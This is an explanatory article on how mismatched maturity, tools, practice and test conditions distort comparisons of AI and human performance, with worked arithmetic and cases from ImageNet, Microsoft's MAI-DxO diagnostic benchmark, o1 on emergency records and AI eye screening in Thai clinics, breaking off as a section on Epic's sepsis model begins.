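# Mismatched maturity in comparisons of human and AI capability

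## What is a maturity mismatch, and how can it change who appears to win?

Researchers have compared artificial intelligence (AI) with people on the same tasks for decades, and the comparisons now cover fields including image recognition, medicine, driving, games and programming. A gap in scores partly reflects how able each side is, but it also reflects how much practice each side had, what equipment it could use, and how closely the test resembled the actual work. *Maturity* means how far people have developed, equipped and tested a system or a human practice under the conditions in which they will use it. A *maturity mismatch* is a comparison in which the two sides differ in maturity and the conclusion ignores the difference.

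Suppose a company builds a program that looks at photographs of concrete bridges and picks out the cracks that need repair. On sharp daylight photographs from a university archive, the program judges 90 in 100 correctly. Bridge inspectors who see the same photographs on a screen judge 70 in 100 correctly, and the company announces that its program beats inspectors by 20 points. At a real bridge, an inspector also taps the concrete with a hammer to listen for hollow spots, carries last year's report, and can call over a colleague. The program gets its photographs from a drone, and some are blurred or show wet or shadowed concrete. The 20-point lead is valid for archive photographs and inspectors without their usual tools, but a highway agency deciding what to buy needs to know how the program would do against the *incumbent*, meaning the established way of doing a task, usually trained people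 with their tools, colleagues and rules.

### The parts of maturity

The three parts of maturity are stage of development, kind of evidence, and elicitation. A system can be far along in one and hardly started in another.

Stage of development is the most familiar kind of maturity. A prototype works when its builders run it, but a product has to work for strangers who will give it bad photographs and not read the manual. Years of use and revision also remove many of the faults that only customers find. Engineers often grade the stage of development with technology readiness levels, a nine-step scale developed at NASA. At level 1 researchers have observed the basic principle, at level 4 the components work in a laboratory, at level 7 a prototype works in its intended environment, and at level 9 the finished system has done the job in real operations.

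The scale does not cover whoever does the job today, but human practices also have stages of maturity. A trainee inspector is at an earlier stage than a licensed one, who works under rules that the profession has revised after its failures. For example, the United States introduced national bridge inspection standards after the Silver Bridge fell into the Ohio River in 1967.

The kind of evidence depends on where the system was observed. *Laboratory evidence* comes from prepared cases, simulations or past records, where no real outcome depends on the answer. *Field evidence* comes from ordinary use, with real users, real data and real consequences. A company could sell the bridge program for five years and still have only laboratory evidence for it. Human work often has the opposite problem. Inspectors may have decades of field experience without anyone having counted the cracks they missed.

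Medicine uses *efficacy* for how well a treatment works under ideal conditions and *effectiveness* for how well it works in ordinary use. Nilsen, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Tempering implementation optimism*, pair these terms with the questions "can it work?" and "does it work in practice?" The answers differ because efficacy trials recruit selected, motivated patients and closely monitor how staff deliver the treatment, while staff in routine care have less time, uneven training and other duties. Brian Flay defined the two kinds of trial in 1986. *The efficacy-effectiveness distinction in trials of alcohol brief intervention* explains that a treatment must be efficacious to be effective, but can be efficacious and still fail in practice. So if a treatment fails in ordinary use without an earlier efficacy trial, nobody can tell whether the treatment is useless or the delivery was poor.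 The owners of a bridge program that disappoints on its first real bridge face the same uncertainty.

The line between laboratory and field is also blurred. Even effectiveness studies, as Nilsen and colleagues point out, often bring extra training, closer monitoring or payments that everyday practice lacks, and people behave differently when they know a researcher is watching. Trial designers use a checklist called PRECIS-2 to rate where a study falls between the two extremes on nine counts, including who takes part, what resources they have and how strictly they must follow the protocol.

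Maturity mismatches also occur in comparisons that don't involve AI. In *When Pills Get a Pass and Lifestyle Treatments Don't*, Krachler, Norberg and colleagues (2026) object that critics require evidence from routine care for a Swedish programme of preventive health talks, but accept statins, a class of cholesterol-lowering drugs, based on controlled trials. Only about half of patients in routine care keep taking medicines as prescribed, so a good part of the benefit seen in trials is lost. The article is an opinion piece defending the talks, but its complaint about unequal standards holds whether or not the talks work.

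*Elicitation* is testers' effort to get the best performance out of a system or a person, through instructions, tools, time and incentives. With current AI, much of this effort goes into the *scaffold*, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. The same model can get very different scores depending on whether it answers a bare question once or has an hour, a search engine and a chance to check its draft. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Hu and Frank showing that incidental demands of a task can mask what a model can do. Similarly, practice, pay, a quiet room and a clear explanation of the scoring can all raise the *human baseline*, the measured human performance that testers compare with an AI's score.

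A human baseline can also be low because of the answer key. Ying and colleagues gave 117 people questions from nine AI benchmarks, or standard test sets, that deal mostly with social and moral judgement. On average, the participants' answers matched the official ones 69.7% of the time. In a task about whether a remark was supportive, they matched 45% of the time, where random guessing would give 50%. An AI that had learned the official answers perfectly would score about 30 percentage points higher than these people overall, but it would be hard to say what ability that difference measured.

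### Performance and competence

Psychologists had this problem with babies and chimpanzees long before they had it with machines. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) borrows a distinction that Noam Chomsky introduced in linguistics between *competence*, which is what a system knows, and *performance*, which is what it does when prompted to use that knowledge. Superficial obstacles can keep a system from showing what it knows. For example, babies drop their toys as if they didn't know that unsupported objects fall. But they stare longer at an object floating with nothing under it than at one resting on a surface, which suggests that they expected the floating object to fall and that their clumsy hands had hidden this knowledge.

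Removing an obstacle can also confirm a difference. Chimpanzees lack the vocal tract needed to speak English, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, among people who taught him sign language. He learned words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar. His failure to learn it is better evidence about chimpanzees than the lack of language in a chimpanzee that was never taught to sign.

From experiments on image recognition Firestone extracts three factors that make a comparison between humans and machines fairer:

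- **Limit machines like humans.** Some images fool a neural network through changes too faint for people to see, and researchers had taken this as proof that networks see in an alien way. Elsayed and colleagues put a model of the human retina in front of the network, so that only coarser changes could get through. The images that still fooled the network then fooled people as well, if they saw them briefly. Game researchers have worked out limits of this kind for matches between programs and champions.
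- **Limit humans like machines.** A network that labels a patch of visual noise "crossword puzzle" has no way to answer "noise", because it must choose from a fixed list. Zhou and Firestone made people choose from labels on the same list, and the people agreed with the network more often than chance would predict.
- **Align the task with each side.** People can recognise an object from a small crop of a photograph until the crop shrinks past a critical size, when they abruptly fail. Networks had seemed to fail gradually, but experimenters had picked the crops by testing people. When Funke and colleagues picked crops by testing the network, the network failed abruptly too.

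Some differences between people and machines remain even when the comparison is fair. Kim and colleagues trained nine image-recognition networks to judge whether two shapes were the same, and all nine performed at or near chance. On one such problem, people needed six examples, while the best network learned nothing useful from a million. Firestone found no handicap in the test to explain the gap, and concluded that it was probably fundamental for networks of that design.

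Firestone wants to measure competence, and so wants to remove obstacles to performance. The highway agency needs to know how well each option performs with those obstacles in place, including blur if drones take blurred photographs. The right design for the scientist is usually a *matched comparison*, in which both sides have equivalent preparation, tools, time and test conditions. For the agency it is usually an *as-available comparison* of the options a user could choose today, with their advantages and flaws. The bridge company's test was neither, because its inspectors had the same photographs as the program but lacked its long training on photographs and the tools they use at the bridge.

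### Taking an observed gap apart

A little arithmetic shows how much such a mismatch can matter. The gap that the company announced is the AI's laboratory score minus the inspectors' score in the test. Adding and subtracting the two field scores changes nothing in the total, and it splits the gap into three pieces:

observed gap = (AI in field − human in field) + (AI in laboratory − AI in field) + (human in field − human as tested)

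The piece that the agency cares about is AI in field minus human in field, the field gap. The other pieces measure what the AI loses on leaving the laboratory and what the people gain on getting their usual working conditions back. Suppose that the program, which scored 90 in the laboratory, scores 75 on drone photographs, and that the inspectors, who scored 70 without their tools, score 80 with them. Then:

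20 = (75 − 80) + (90 − 75) + (80 − 70) = −5 + 15 + 10

The program that won by 20 points in the announcement is 5 points behind at the bridges.

The announced gap is wrong when moving from the laboratory to real bridges changes the two scores by different amounts. If the program and the inspectors each scored 15 points lower on real bridges, the gap would be exactly right, even though the laboratory test was easier. The ranking flips only when the difference between the two changes is larger than the observed lead. Here the program drops 15 points and the inspectors rise 10, so the announced gap is off by 25 points, which turns a lead of 20 into a deficit of 5.

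The formula tracks changes in the scores but does not explain them, and it requires all four scores to be on the same scale. A typical laboratory comparison yields only two of the four, the AI's laboratory score and the human score in the test. Someone has to measure the two field scores separately, because otherwise anyone can fill in whatever values they like.

It is tempting to assume that people always do better at work than in a test that takes away their tools. They may do worse, because people at work are tired and hurried. Say the inspectors reach their last bridge at four in the morning, with the traffic lane due to reopen, and score 60:

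20 = (75 − 60) + (90 − 75) + (60 − 70) = 15 + 15 − 10

The announcement is the same as before, down to the last digit, and now the program leads by 15 at the bridges.

Both signs appear in real measurements. In *Tuberculosis detection and the challenges of integrated care in rural China*, Sylvia, Xue and colleagues (2017) trained local people to act out a classic case of tuberculosis and sent them unannounced to clinics and hospitals. The doctors managed 41% of 274 visits correctly, by a lenient standard that accepted a referral, a chest X-ray or a sputum test. When researchers gave the same doctors the same case as an open test of knowledge, the rate of correct management was 45 percentage points higher. *Lessons on the quality of tuberculosis diagnosis from standardized patients* describes a similar pair of studies in Delhi, which found a gap of 62 points in the use of X-rays and sputum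 tests. An AI that tied with the Chinese doctors on the test and kept its score in the clinic would be 45 points ahead of them there. The gap shows that the doctors knew more than they put into practice, but it does not by itself show that haste or tiredness was to blame.

*The "laboratory" effect* (2008) found the opposite for mammograms. Nine experienced radiologists reread, in an experiment, screening images they had already read in the clinic. Their clinical readings had been significantly better on average and had varied less between radiologists. An AI that beat these radiologists in the experiment would have been up against better readings in the clinic. Comparisons of AI with doctors on prepared cases therefore contain an error, and no one can tell from the design alone which side it favors.

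Mismatches can also make AI appear to lose. Firestone mentions "anthropofabulation", the philosopher Cameron Buckner's word for a habit of inflating human intelligence in comparisons with other creatures. People picture a skilled person on a good day and hold a machine in poor conditions to that standard. For the bridges, imagine a university team that tests a two-year-old model, puts one bare question to it per photograph, and gets a score of 60. The team's human baseline comes from senior inspectors with hammers and plenty of time, who score 80. The team reports that AI trails inspectors by 20 points. Meanwhile the current version of the model, with a scaffold that lets it zoom in and look up last year's photographs, would score 78 at real bridges, where ordinary inspectors on ordinary shifts score 75. With "AI as tested" in place of "AI in laboratory", the sum is:

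−20 = (78 − 75) + (60 − 78) + (75 − 80) = 3 − 18 − 5

So the AI appears to lose by 20 points but is 3 points ahead in use. The −18 combines two opposing effects. If the current version would score 88 in the laboratory, then age and poor equipment lowered the AI's score in the team's test by 28 points, while the laboratory's easy conditions raised it by 10. Published research is prone to this error because models change faster than journals publish. But if the agency could buy only the two-year-old version, the formula should use that version's field score.

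### The ImageNet human baseline

The most famous human baseline in image recognition shows how much the human's training can change a result. ImageNet is a collection of millions of labelled photographs. In its annual contest, which began in 2010, programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories, with five guesses for each photograph. The top-5 error is the share of photographs for which all five guesses were wrong. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) reports that the winning error fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 2.25% in 2017, and compares these figures with an error of about 5% for "a trained human".

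*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), by Olga Russakovsky and colleagues, compared two human labellers with GoogLeNet, the winning program of 2014. The labellers worked at about one image a minute and could consult 13 sample pictures of every category. One practised on 500 images, then labelled 1,500 and beat GoogLeNet, with an error of 5.1% against the program's 6.8% on the same images. The other practised on 100 images, then labelled 258 and lost badly, with an error of 12.0% against GoogLeNet's 5.8%. With only two people, practice may not fully explain the difference. But nearly half of the less practised labeller's mistakes came from failing to notice that the right category was on the list, and such mistakes become rarer with familiarity.

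People with no training do even worse. Five volunteers in AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) had a median accuracy of 81%, or an error rate of 19%. They were the researchers and a few friends, and they could take as long as they liked.

The year machines overtook people at this task depends on which people they are compared with. Against the untrained volunteers, it was 2012, when the winning program had an error rate of 16.4%. Against the labeller who had practised on 100 images, it was 2013, by a narrow margin. Against the labeller who had practised on 500, it was 2015, when *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, by Kaiming He and colleagues, reported an error rate of 4.94% and called it the first published result to surpass humans on the challenge. The paper added that this did not show machine vision to be better than human vision at recognising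 objects in general.

A team of people would have stayed ahead of the programs for longer. On the 204 images that both of Russakovsky's labellers saw, at least one of them was right on all but five, an error rate of 2.4%, compared with 4.9% for GoogLeNet. The 2.4% understates the error the pair would have made in practice, because they would have had to decide whose answer to use, but no winning program matched it until about 2017.

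Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, then gave human labellers preparation closer to a professional's. Five labellers practised on 3,000 images, drilled on the categories they found hardest, and took advice on dog breeds from a kennel club member. While labelling, they could consult a guide and 100 sample pictures per category. Each answer was a single guess, which counted as right if it named anything that reviewers agreed was in the picture, so the scores cannot be compared directly with the older top-5 figures. On this measure, the five were 3 to 9 percentage points better than the early 2015 models that had prompted the first claims of superhuman accuracy. Only the newest models of 2020 matched the best labeller.

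In the same experiment, changing the test lowered the best model's score more than the best human labeller's. Half of the photographs came from the original ImageNet set and half from a newer set that other researchers had gathered by nearly the same procedure. On the original photographs, the model scored 95.5% and the labeller 97.3%. On the newer ones, the model scored 89.6% and the labeller 96.5%, so the gap grew from about two points to about seven, even though both sets were laboratory evidence.

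The five labellers also co-wrote the study, so they had more reason to persevere than most people would. Three had seen the test images earlier and then avoided them for six months to let the memory fade. The other two, who had never seen the images, scored at least as well as the best model on both sets.

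## Do doctors lose to AI because of how the doctors were tested?

A doctor who sees an unfamiliar illness looks things up, asks a colleague or refers the patient to a specialist. In June 2025 Microsoft announced that its diagnostic system had solved four times as many difficult cases as a group of doctors, each of whom had to work alone and from memory. In October 2026 the company published a new comparison in the journal *Science*, in which the system solved a little over twice as many cases as doctors who could use textbooks and the internet. The lack of reference materials explains part of the original lead, but most of it remains, at least against generalists who work alone.

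### How the Microsoft test works

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) introduced the system, called MAI-DxO (Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator), and a test called SDBench, built from 304 cases in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The journal prints these cases to teach doctors, so it picks hard and instructive ones.

A player, human or machine, starts with two or three sentences about a patient, for example that a 52-year-old man in Argentina has a fever and failing lungs. The player can then ask about the patient's history, order tests, or commit to a single diagnosis. A language model called the Gatekeeper has the full case file and releases a finding only when the player asks for it. If a player orders a test that the published case doesn't mention, the Gatekeeper makes up a plausible result, because answering "not available" would reveal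 that the player was on the wrong track.

Another model, the Judge, scores the final diagnosis against the published one on a five-point scale, and a 4 or 5 counts as correct. A 4 means the player named the right disease but missed a detail, and treatment would stay largely the same. The benchmark also adds up what the investigation would cost, at $300 a visit plus the price of every medical test.

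Most earlier tests gave the AI all the facts at once, along with a list of possible answers. "No patient ever came to see me with a nice summary," Dominic King, who heads Microsoft AI's health unit, says in The Express Tribune's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026).

MAI-DxO is a scaffold that makes one language model play five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diseases, one picks tests, one argues against the leading diagnosis, one objects to needless expense, and one checks the work for errors. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. OpenAI's model o3, working without the scaffold, suspected an antibiotic was the cause, ordered a brain scan among other tests, and got the diagnosis wrong at a cost of $3,431. The MAI-DxO panel asked about hand sanitizer before ordering any tests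 and reached the right diagnosis for $795.

The human participants were 21 doctors from the United States and Britain, with a median of 12 years' experience. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were generalists in hospitals. They typed their questions into a chat window, tried 36 cases each on average, and spent about 12 minutes on a case. The researchers forbade all outside resources, including search engines and language models, because the original cases are online and a search could turn up the answer.

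The doctors solved 19.9% of their cases. MAI-DxO, running on o3, solved 79.9% in a version that kept costs down and 85.5% in the most accurate version, which runs several panels in parallel and uses another panel to choose the final answer. Microsoft AI's announcement, *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, called the 21 doctors "experts". They were experts in general medicine, but many of the cases were well outside that field.

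### What else could explain the first result

The doctors had disadvantages besides the missing textbooks. Microsoft's developers could refine the scaffold on 248 older cases before they ran it on the 56 newest. The doctors worked only on those 56 and never learned whether their answers were right, so they had little chance to improve with practice. The researchers also asked them to finish as many cases as possible, which may have encouraged them to rush.

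But the refined scaffold cannot explain the AI's lead, because models did well without it. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, solved 49.3% of the cases with only short instructions, while the best of the 21 doctors solved 41%. The models are also unlikely to have won by remembering published cases. Most of the 56 newest cases appeared after the models' training data ended, and MAI-DxO did about as well on these as on the older ones. The published AI scores cover all 304 cases, but the AI systems tended to do better on the 56 that the doctors saw, so scoring both on the same cases would have widened the gap.

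The scoring could also have introduced error. The Judge ran on o3, the same model that MAI-DxO used, and might have given higher scores to answers written in its own style. To check this, Microsoft's in-house physicians regraded 112 answers, half from MAI-DxO and half from the doctors. They disagreed with the Judge on five, and thought its grading was too strict on four of those. Mistakes at that rate could change a score by a few points, but the gap between MAI-DxO and the doctors was 60 points or more.

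### The second human baseline

*Science* published the new version on 22 October 2026. In it, physicians without reference materials scored 22% on the New England Journal cases, and physicians with textbooks and online references scored 36%, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Microsoft also added a set of more typical cases from emergency departments.

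| Comparison | Doctors | MAI-DxO | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 paper, no references | 20% | 80–85.5% | 60–66 | 4.0–4.3 |
| *Science*, no references | 22% | 83% | 61 | 3.8 |
| *Science*, textbooks and internet | 36% | 83% | 47 | 2.3 |
| *Science*, emergency cases | 47% | 80% | 33 | 1.7 |

From the first row to the third, the ratio nearly halves, while the gap shrinks by only about a quarter. The ratio falls so much because the doctors' original score was low, and solving another 16 cases in 100 nearly doubles a score of 20. The ratio of errors changes less. In the *Science* version, doctors without references missed 78 cases in 100, doctors with references missed 64, and the system missed 17. Doctors made 4.6 times as many errors as the system when they had no references, and 3.8 times as many when they did. Compared with doctors who had references, the system was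 no longer "four times as accurate", but it still made only slightly more than a quarter as many errors.

The textbooks may not account for the whole change from 20% to 36%, because Microsoft changed other things between the two versions. One was the underlying model, which went from o3 to GPT-5, according to DoNews' *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), a Chinese report on the *Science* paper. The new model made little difference to the AI's score. GPT-5 scored 78.9% without the scaffold, compared with 78.6% for o3, and its 83.2% with the scaffold was within the range MAI-DxO had already reached in 2025. So nearly all of the narrowing of the gap between doctors and AI came from the doctors' higher score.

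Even the doctors without references scored 2 points higher in the *Science* version than their counterparts in 2025. A fairer estimate of how much references helped therefore compares the two groups within the *Science* version, where doctors scored 36 with references and 22 without, a difference of 14 points. That estimate assumes the two groups were equally skilled and faced equally hard cases. Individual doctors differ a great deal (the best one in 2025 scored twice the average), so a few strong participants could move the average of a small group by several points.

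The doctors with references also spent more on investigations, an average of $4,725 per case according to DoNews, compared with $2,963 for the doctors in the 2025 paper. If both versions priced tests the same way, these doctors ordered more tests or more expensive ones. Nori and colleagues found in 2025 that doctors who spent more tended to be more accurate, so some of the 14 points may have come from extra tests, perhaps suggested by the doctors' reading.

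Microsoft's claim that its system is cheaper than doctors also depends on the version of the system. The version that scored 83.2% spent $5,430 per case, more than the doctors with references. A version with a budget scored 80.9% and spent $2,241 per case, less than half as much as those doctors.

The 36% score may also overstate the doctors' diagnostic skill. The researchers had banned searching in 2025 because the cases are online. If any doctor in the later test found the published case while looking something up, that raised the score without any diagnostic skill, and the AI's true lead over doctors with references is larger than 47 points.

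The choice of cases affected the gap about as much as the references did. On 325 emergency cases, the doctors solved 47% and the system 80%, which narrows the gap by another 14 points. The New England Journal cases are also a poor sample of medicine. Generalists spend much of the day ruling out serious diseases, but none of the patients in these cases turns out to be healthy or to have something harmless. The test therefore cannot measure how often MAI-DxO would diagnose a serious disease in someone who doesn't have one.

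### Doctors and o1 on the same emergency records

*Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science* on 30 April 2026, reports six experiments. The one with the best-matched human baseline tested AI on emergency patients, using the notes that hospital staff had written at the time.

The researchers picked 76 patients at random from the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. OpenAI's model o1 and two experienced specialists in internal medicine worked from the patients' records at three points: at triage on arrival, when a nurse decides how urgent the case is; after the first examination by an emergency physician; and on admission to the hospital. Each time they listed up to five possible diagnoses. Two other physicians scored the lists without knowing who had written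 them, and could almost never tell. A list counted as correct if it contained the true diagnosis or something very close.

| Moment | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| First examination | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

Among the 76 patients, o1 led the better physician by nine patients at triage and two at admission. The two graders gave the same score only 54% of the time, and that much disagreement matters much more for a lead of two patients than for a lead of nine. The differences were statistically significant at the first two stages but not at admission.

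Both sides had the same text, so the comparison was matched on information. But o1 could use only text here, while a doctor at the bedside also sees how pale the patient is and hears how hard the patient is breathing. Brodeur and colleagues stress this limit. It probably matters most at triage, where o1 had its largest lead, because the record contains very little at that point and looking at the patient would add the most.

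The physicians were also internists, who usually take over once a patient is admitted, and emergency physicians might have done better on the early notes. Diagnosis is only part of what emergency staff do. They mainly decide who needs treatment first and who can go home, so the researchers call the experiment a proof of concept.

Michigan Public reported this experiment under the headline *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026). The records were real, but no patient's treatment depended on the answers, so the result is still laboratory evidence. David Reich, chief clinical officer of the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York, who was not involved in the study, told the broadcaster that the model was quite accurate. He saw the open question as how to bring it into hospital work in a way that improves care.

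### Written cases

The other five experiments used written cases and o1-preview, an early release of o1. Their results are less uniform than the headlines suggest.

On 143 New England Journal cases of the kind Microsoft used, o1-preview listed the right diagnosis 78.3% of the time and put it first 52% of the time. On 101 of these cases, it also beat physicians from an earlier study. But it received each case as a complete summary. Nori and colleagues had criticised an earlier version of this work for using that format, which assumes that someone has already asked the right questions and ordered the right tests. The researchers did ask o1-preview to choose the next test in 136 cases, and it chose correctly in 87.5%.

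In another experiment, graders used a 10-point scale for how well doctors document their clinical reasoning. On 20 teaching cases, o1-preview got full marks for 78 of 80 write-ups, fully qualified physicians for 28 of 80, and doctors in training for 16 of 72. Such a scale rewards complete write-ups, which a language model produces easily and a busy doctor may cut short. The graders also counted how many of the dangerous diagnoses that a doctor must not overlook appeared in each answer, and on that measure the model had no significant lead over either group.

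The researchers also compared o1-preview with 553 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who had estimated how likely a disease was before and after a test result. The model did about as well as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, and the clinicians' estimates varied far more than either model's. The model beat the clinicians most clearly in a case of suspected heart disease, where it was much better at judging what a test result implied.

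The largest gap was in five cases about management, or what to do next for a patient. The median score was 89% for o1-preview and 34% for physicians with conventional resources such as reference works and search. These physicians had tools, unlike the doctors in Microsoft's first test, so a lack of tools cannot explain the gap. But their answers came from an earlier study.

### Historical controls

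A *historical control* is a comparison group whose results come from an earlier study. Medical researchers distrust such groups because other things may have changed since then. If a hospital gives a new drug to this year's patients and compares them with patients from ten years ago, every other improvement in care over that decade will look like an effect of the drug. Similarly, when an AI is compared with doctors tested in an earlier study, the graders, the instructions or the time allowed may have changed between the two studies. The graders may also know that every new answer comes from a machine.

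The management cases show how much can depend on this. After adjusting for differences between cases, Brodeur and colleagues put o1-preview 48.4 points above the physicians with conventional resources and 41.0 points above GPT-4. The earlier study had tested GPT-4 as well as the physicians, so the lead splits into two parts:

48.4 = 41.0 (o1-preview over GPT-4) + 7.4 (GPT-4 over physicians)

Only 7.4 points of the gap are between an AI model and doctors in the same study. The other 41 points are between two AI models whose answers were graded in different rounds. The newer model may have been that much better at planning care, since it was built to reason at length before answering. But more generous grading in the second round would have produced the same figure. Graders could check this by rescoring some of the old answers mixed in with the new ones, without knowing which were which.

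The same subtraction gives a different result for six older diagnostic cases, whose owners have never released them, so no model could have learned the answers. On these cases, o1-preview scored 20.2 points higher than physicians with conventional resources, but only 4.4 points higher than GPT-4. The other 15.8 points are GPT-4's lead over the physicians within the earlier study, so differences between grading rounds could not have created them. But because there were only six cases, even the full 20.2-point lead narrowly missed statistical significance.

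The AI in these comparisons was also out of date. OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, 19 months before the paper came out, and Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that newer models had replaced it and would probably do at least as well. The historical controls may have made AI look better than it was, but using an old model understated the ability of the AI a hospital could have bought in April 2026, and the two errors may not cancel out.

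The researchers also note that clinicians had tidied up many of the written cases, so the results may overstate how well AI would do with the messy notes of ordinary practice. They add that their material came from internal and emergency medicine, and that results might differ in surgery or other specialties.

### Better tools, or better company?

Doctors could also use AI alongside textbooks and the internet. The studies that supplied the historical controls also tested physicians who could consult GPT-4. On the management cases, these physicians scored 41%, compared with 34% for those with conventional resources and 42% for GPT-4 alone. On the older diagnostic cases, they scored 76%, compared with 74% for those with conventional resources and 92% for GPT-4 alone. Access to GPT-4 added only a few points. A current model might help doctors more, but they won't necessarily do as well with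 it as the model does alone.

Leaving out specialists is a bigger omission. According to the Korean journalist 박 (2026), in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, the technology site TechCrunch objected that specialists or teams handle cases this hard in real hospitals. Nori and colleagues had raised the point themselves in 2025, giving the example of a patient with an undiagnosed cancer, whom a primary care doctor would refer to a cancer specialist for the later tests. They also argued that no single doctor can be expected to master the full range of these cases, and left open whether AI should compete with individual doctors or with whole hospital teams.

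The answer depends on who would otherwise see the patient. In a remote clinic with one doctor, the alternative to AI is a generalist with reference books, so the comparison in *Science* is close to the right one. At a large hospital, the alternative is a generalist who can call on specialists. Each New England Journal case has a known answer because somebody eventually worked it out, usually with the help of specialists and a laboratory. Such teams would not necessarily score 100% on SDBench, since cases that nobody solved rarely become teaching cases, but the 36% success rate of single generalists is a poor estimate of what a hospital can do.

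A rough calculation shows how much teamwork could help. Suppose that each doctor in a team solves 36% of the cases, that their successes are independent, and that the team recognises the right answer whenever one member proposes it. A team of *n* doctors then fails only when every member fails, so it solves 1 − 0.64ⁿ of the cases. Two doctors would solve 59%, three 74%, and four 83%, the same as MAI-DxO.

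Real generalists would do worse than this, because a case that baffles one tends to baffle the others, and teams sometimes talk themselves out of the right answer. Specialists could do better, because each knows diseases that the others don't. MAI-DxO also uses a simulated team, but this adds only a few points to its score.

Microsoft tested no specialists or teams, so its results establish a large lead over only one kind of doctor under one set of conditions. Access to references reduced MAI-DxO's lead from 61 points to about 47, which is still too large for scoring errors or differences between small groups of doctors to explain. On more typical emergency cases the lead was 33 points, and in Boston, o1's lead over the better internist shrank to under 3 points once the hospital had enough information to admit the patient. There is good reason to expect that AI would improve on the first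 ideas of a clinic's only generalist about a puzzling case, but the gap between AI and a hospital's on-call specialists has not been measured. Microsoft's next study, at Beth Israel Deaconess, will have patients interact with MAI-DxO directly and compare its assessments with those of physicians.

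## What happens to medical AI between the laboratory and the clinic?

MAI-DxO and o1 were tested on case files that trained people had written. In a clinic, a photograph may be too dark, a patient may leave out the main symptom, and a doctor may be too busy to read the AI's advice. Most patients also don't have the disease the AI is checking for. Each of these can change how well AI performs, usually for the worse. But in a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, AI did at least as well in practice as laboratory tests had suggested.

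### How the mix of patients changes a result

*Sensitivity* is the share of people with a disease whom a test flags, and *specificity* is the share of people without it whom the test clears. Suppose a program has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and it tests 1,000 people.

| | Half have the disease | 1% have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| People with the disease | 500 | 10 |
| Correct positives | 450 | 9 |
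| People without the disease | 500 | 990 |
| False positives | 50 | 99 |
| Share of positives that are correct | 90% | 8% |

The program is the same in both columns, but in the second one 99 healthy people get a false alarm for every 9 patients it finds. The general formula for the share of positives that are correct, called the positive predictive value, is:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

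Prevalence is the share of people tested who have the disease. When it is low, specificity matters far more than sensitivity. At a prevalence of 1%, raising sensitivity to 100% would increase the share of positive results that are correct from 8% to only 9%, while raising specificity to 99% would increase it to 48%. Negative results become more trustworthy as the disease gets rarer. One negative in ten is wrong in the first column, compared with about one in 900 in the second.

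Developers fill their test sets with sick people because they would otherwise have to examine about 50,000 people to find 500 with a disease that affects 1% of the population. The 90% becomes misleading when someone applies it to a screening clinic, where the figure would be lower. A doctor with the same sensitivity and specificity would suffer the same drop, so the mix of patients favours one side only when one side's figure comes from a test set and the other's from a clinic.

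The calculation also assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay fixed, but they often change. Early or mild disease is harder to detect than the clear cases that tend to be included in datasets, and disease is easier to rule out in healthy-looking volunteers than in patients with several other illnesses.

### Eye photographs in Thailand

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the blood vessels of the retina caused by diabetes, and it can eventually lead to blindness. Google developed a program that looks for it in photographs of the back of the eye. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) tested the program on 25,326 images from Thailand's national screening programme. All the images were gradable, meaning clear enough to judge, so the test did not measure how the program handled photographs that were too blurred or dark.

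In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) then observed the program in use and interviewed nurses in eleven Thai clinics. Before the program arrived, a nurse judged each photograph and sent it to an eye specialist for review. They found that nurses varied in how well they could judge the photographs. With the program, the clinic could have an answer while the patient was still there.

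In the first six months, however, the program rejected 393 of 1,838 images, or 21%, as too poor to grade. Many clinics had no room they could darken for photography. Patients with rejected images had to see a specialist elsewhere, sometimes even when the nurse could see nothing wrong. Slow internet connections also held up the queue.

The study did not measure how often the program's diagnoses were correct, so it is not evidence that accuracy fell. But when the program rejects an image, the patient gets no diagnosis. If a program rejects 21% of images and correctly diagnoses 95% of the rest, it correctly diagnoses only 75% of all images.

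A larger study, *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, did measure accuracy in Thai clinics. It covers 7,651 patients screened between December 2018 and March 2020, with regional retina specialists checking every image as a safeguard. The program remained highly accurate outside the laboratory, at 94.7% for sight-threatening disease. However, the clinics referred 31.5% of patients to a specialist, some of them because their photographs were too poor for the program to grade. *Artificial Intelligence Deployment Diabetic Retinopathy*, a commentary on the study, lists open questions about the benefits, such as whether patients who get an immediate answer are more likely to keep their referral appointment.

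### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the organs and can kill within days. In 2018 Epic Systems, an American company that sells software for electronic health records, released a model that calculated each patient's risk of sepsis and alerted staff when it was high. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

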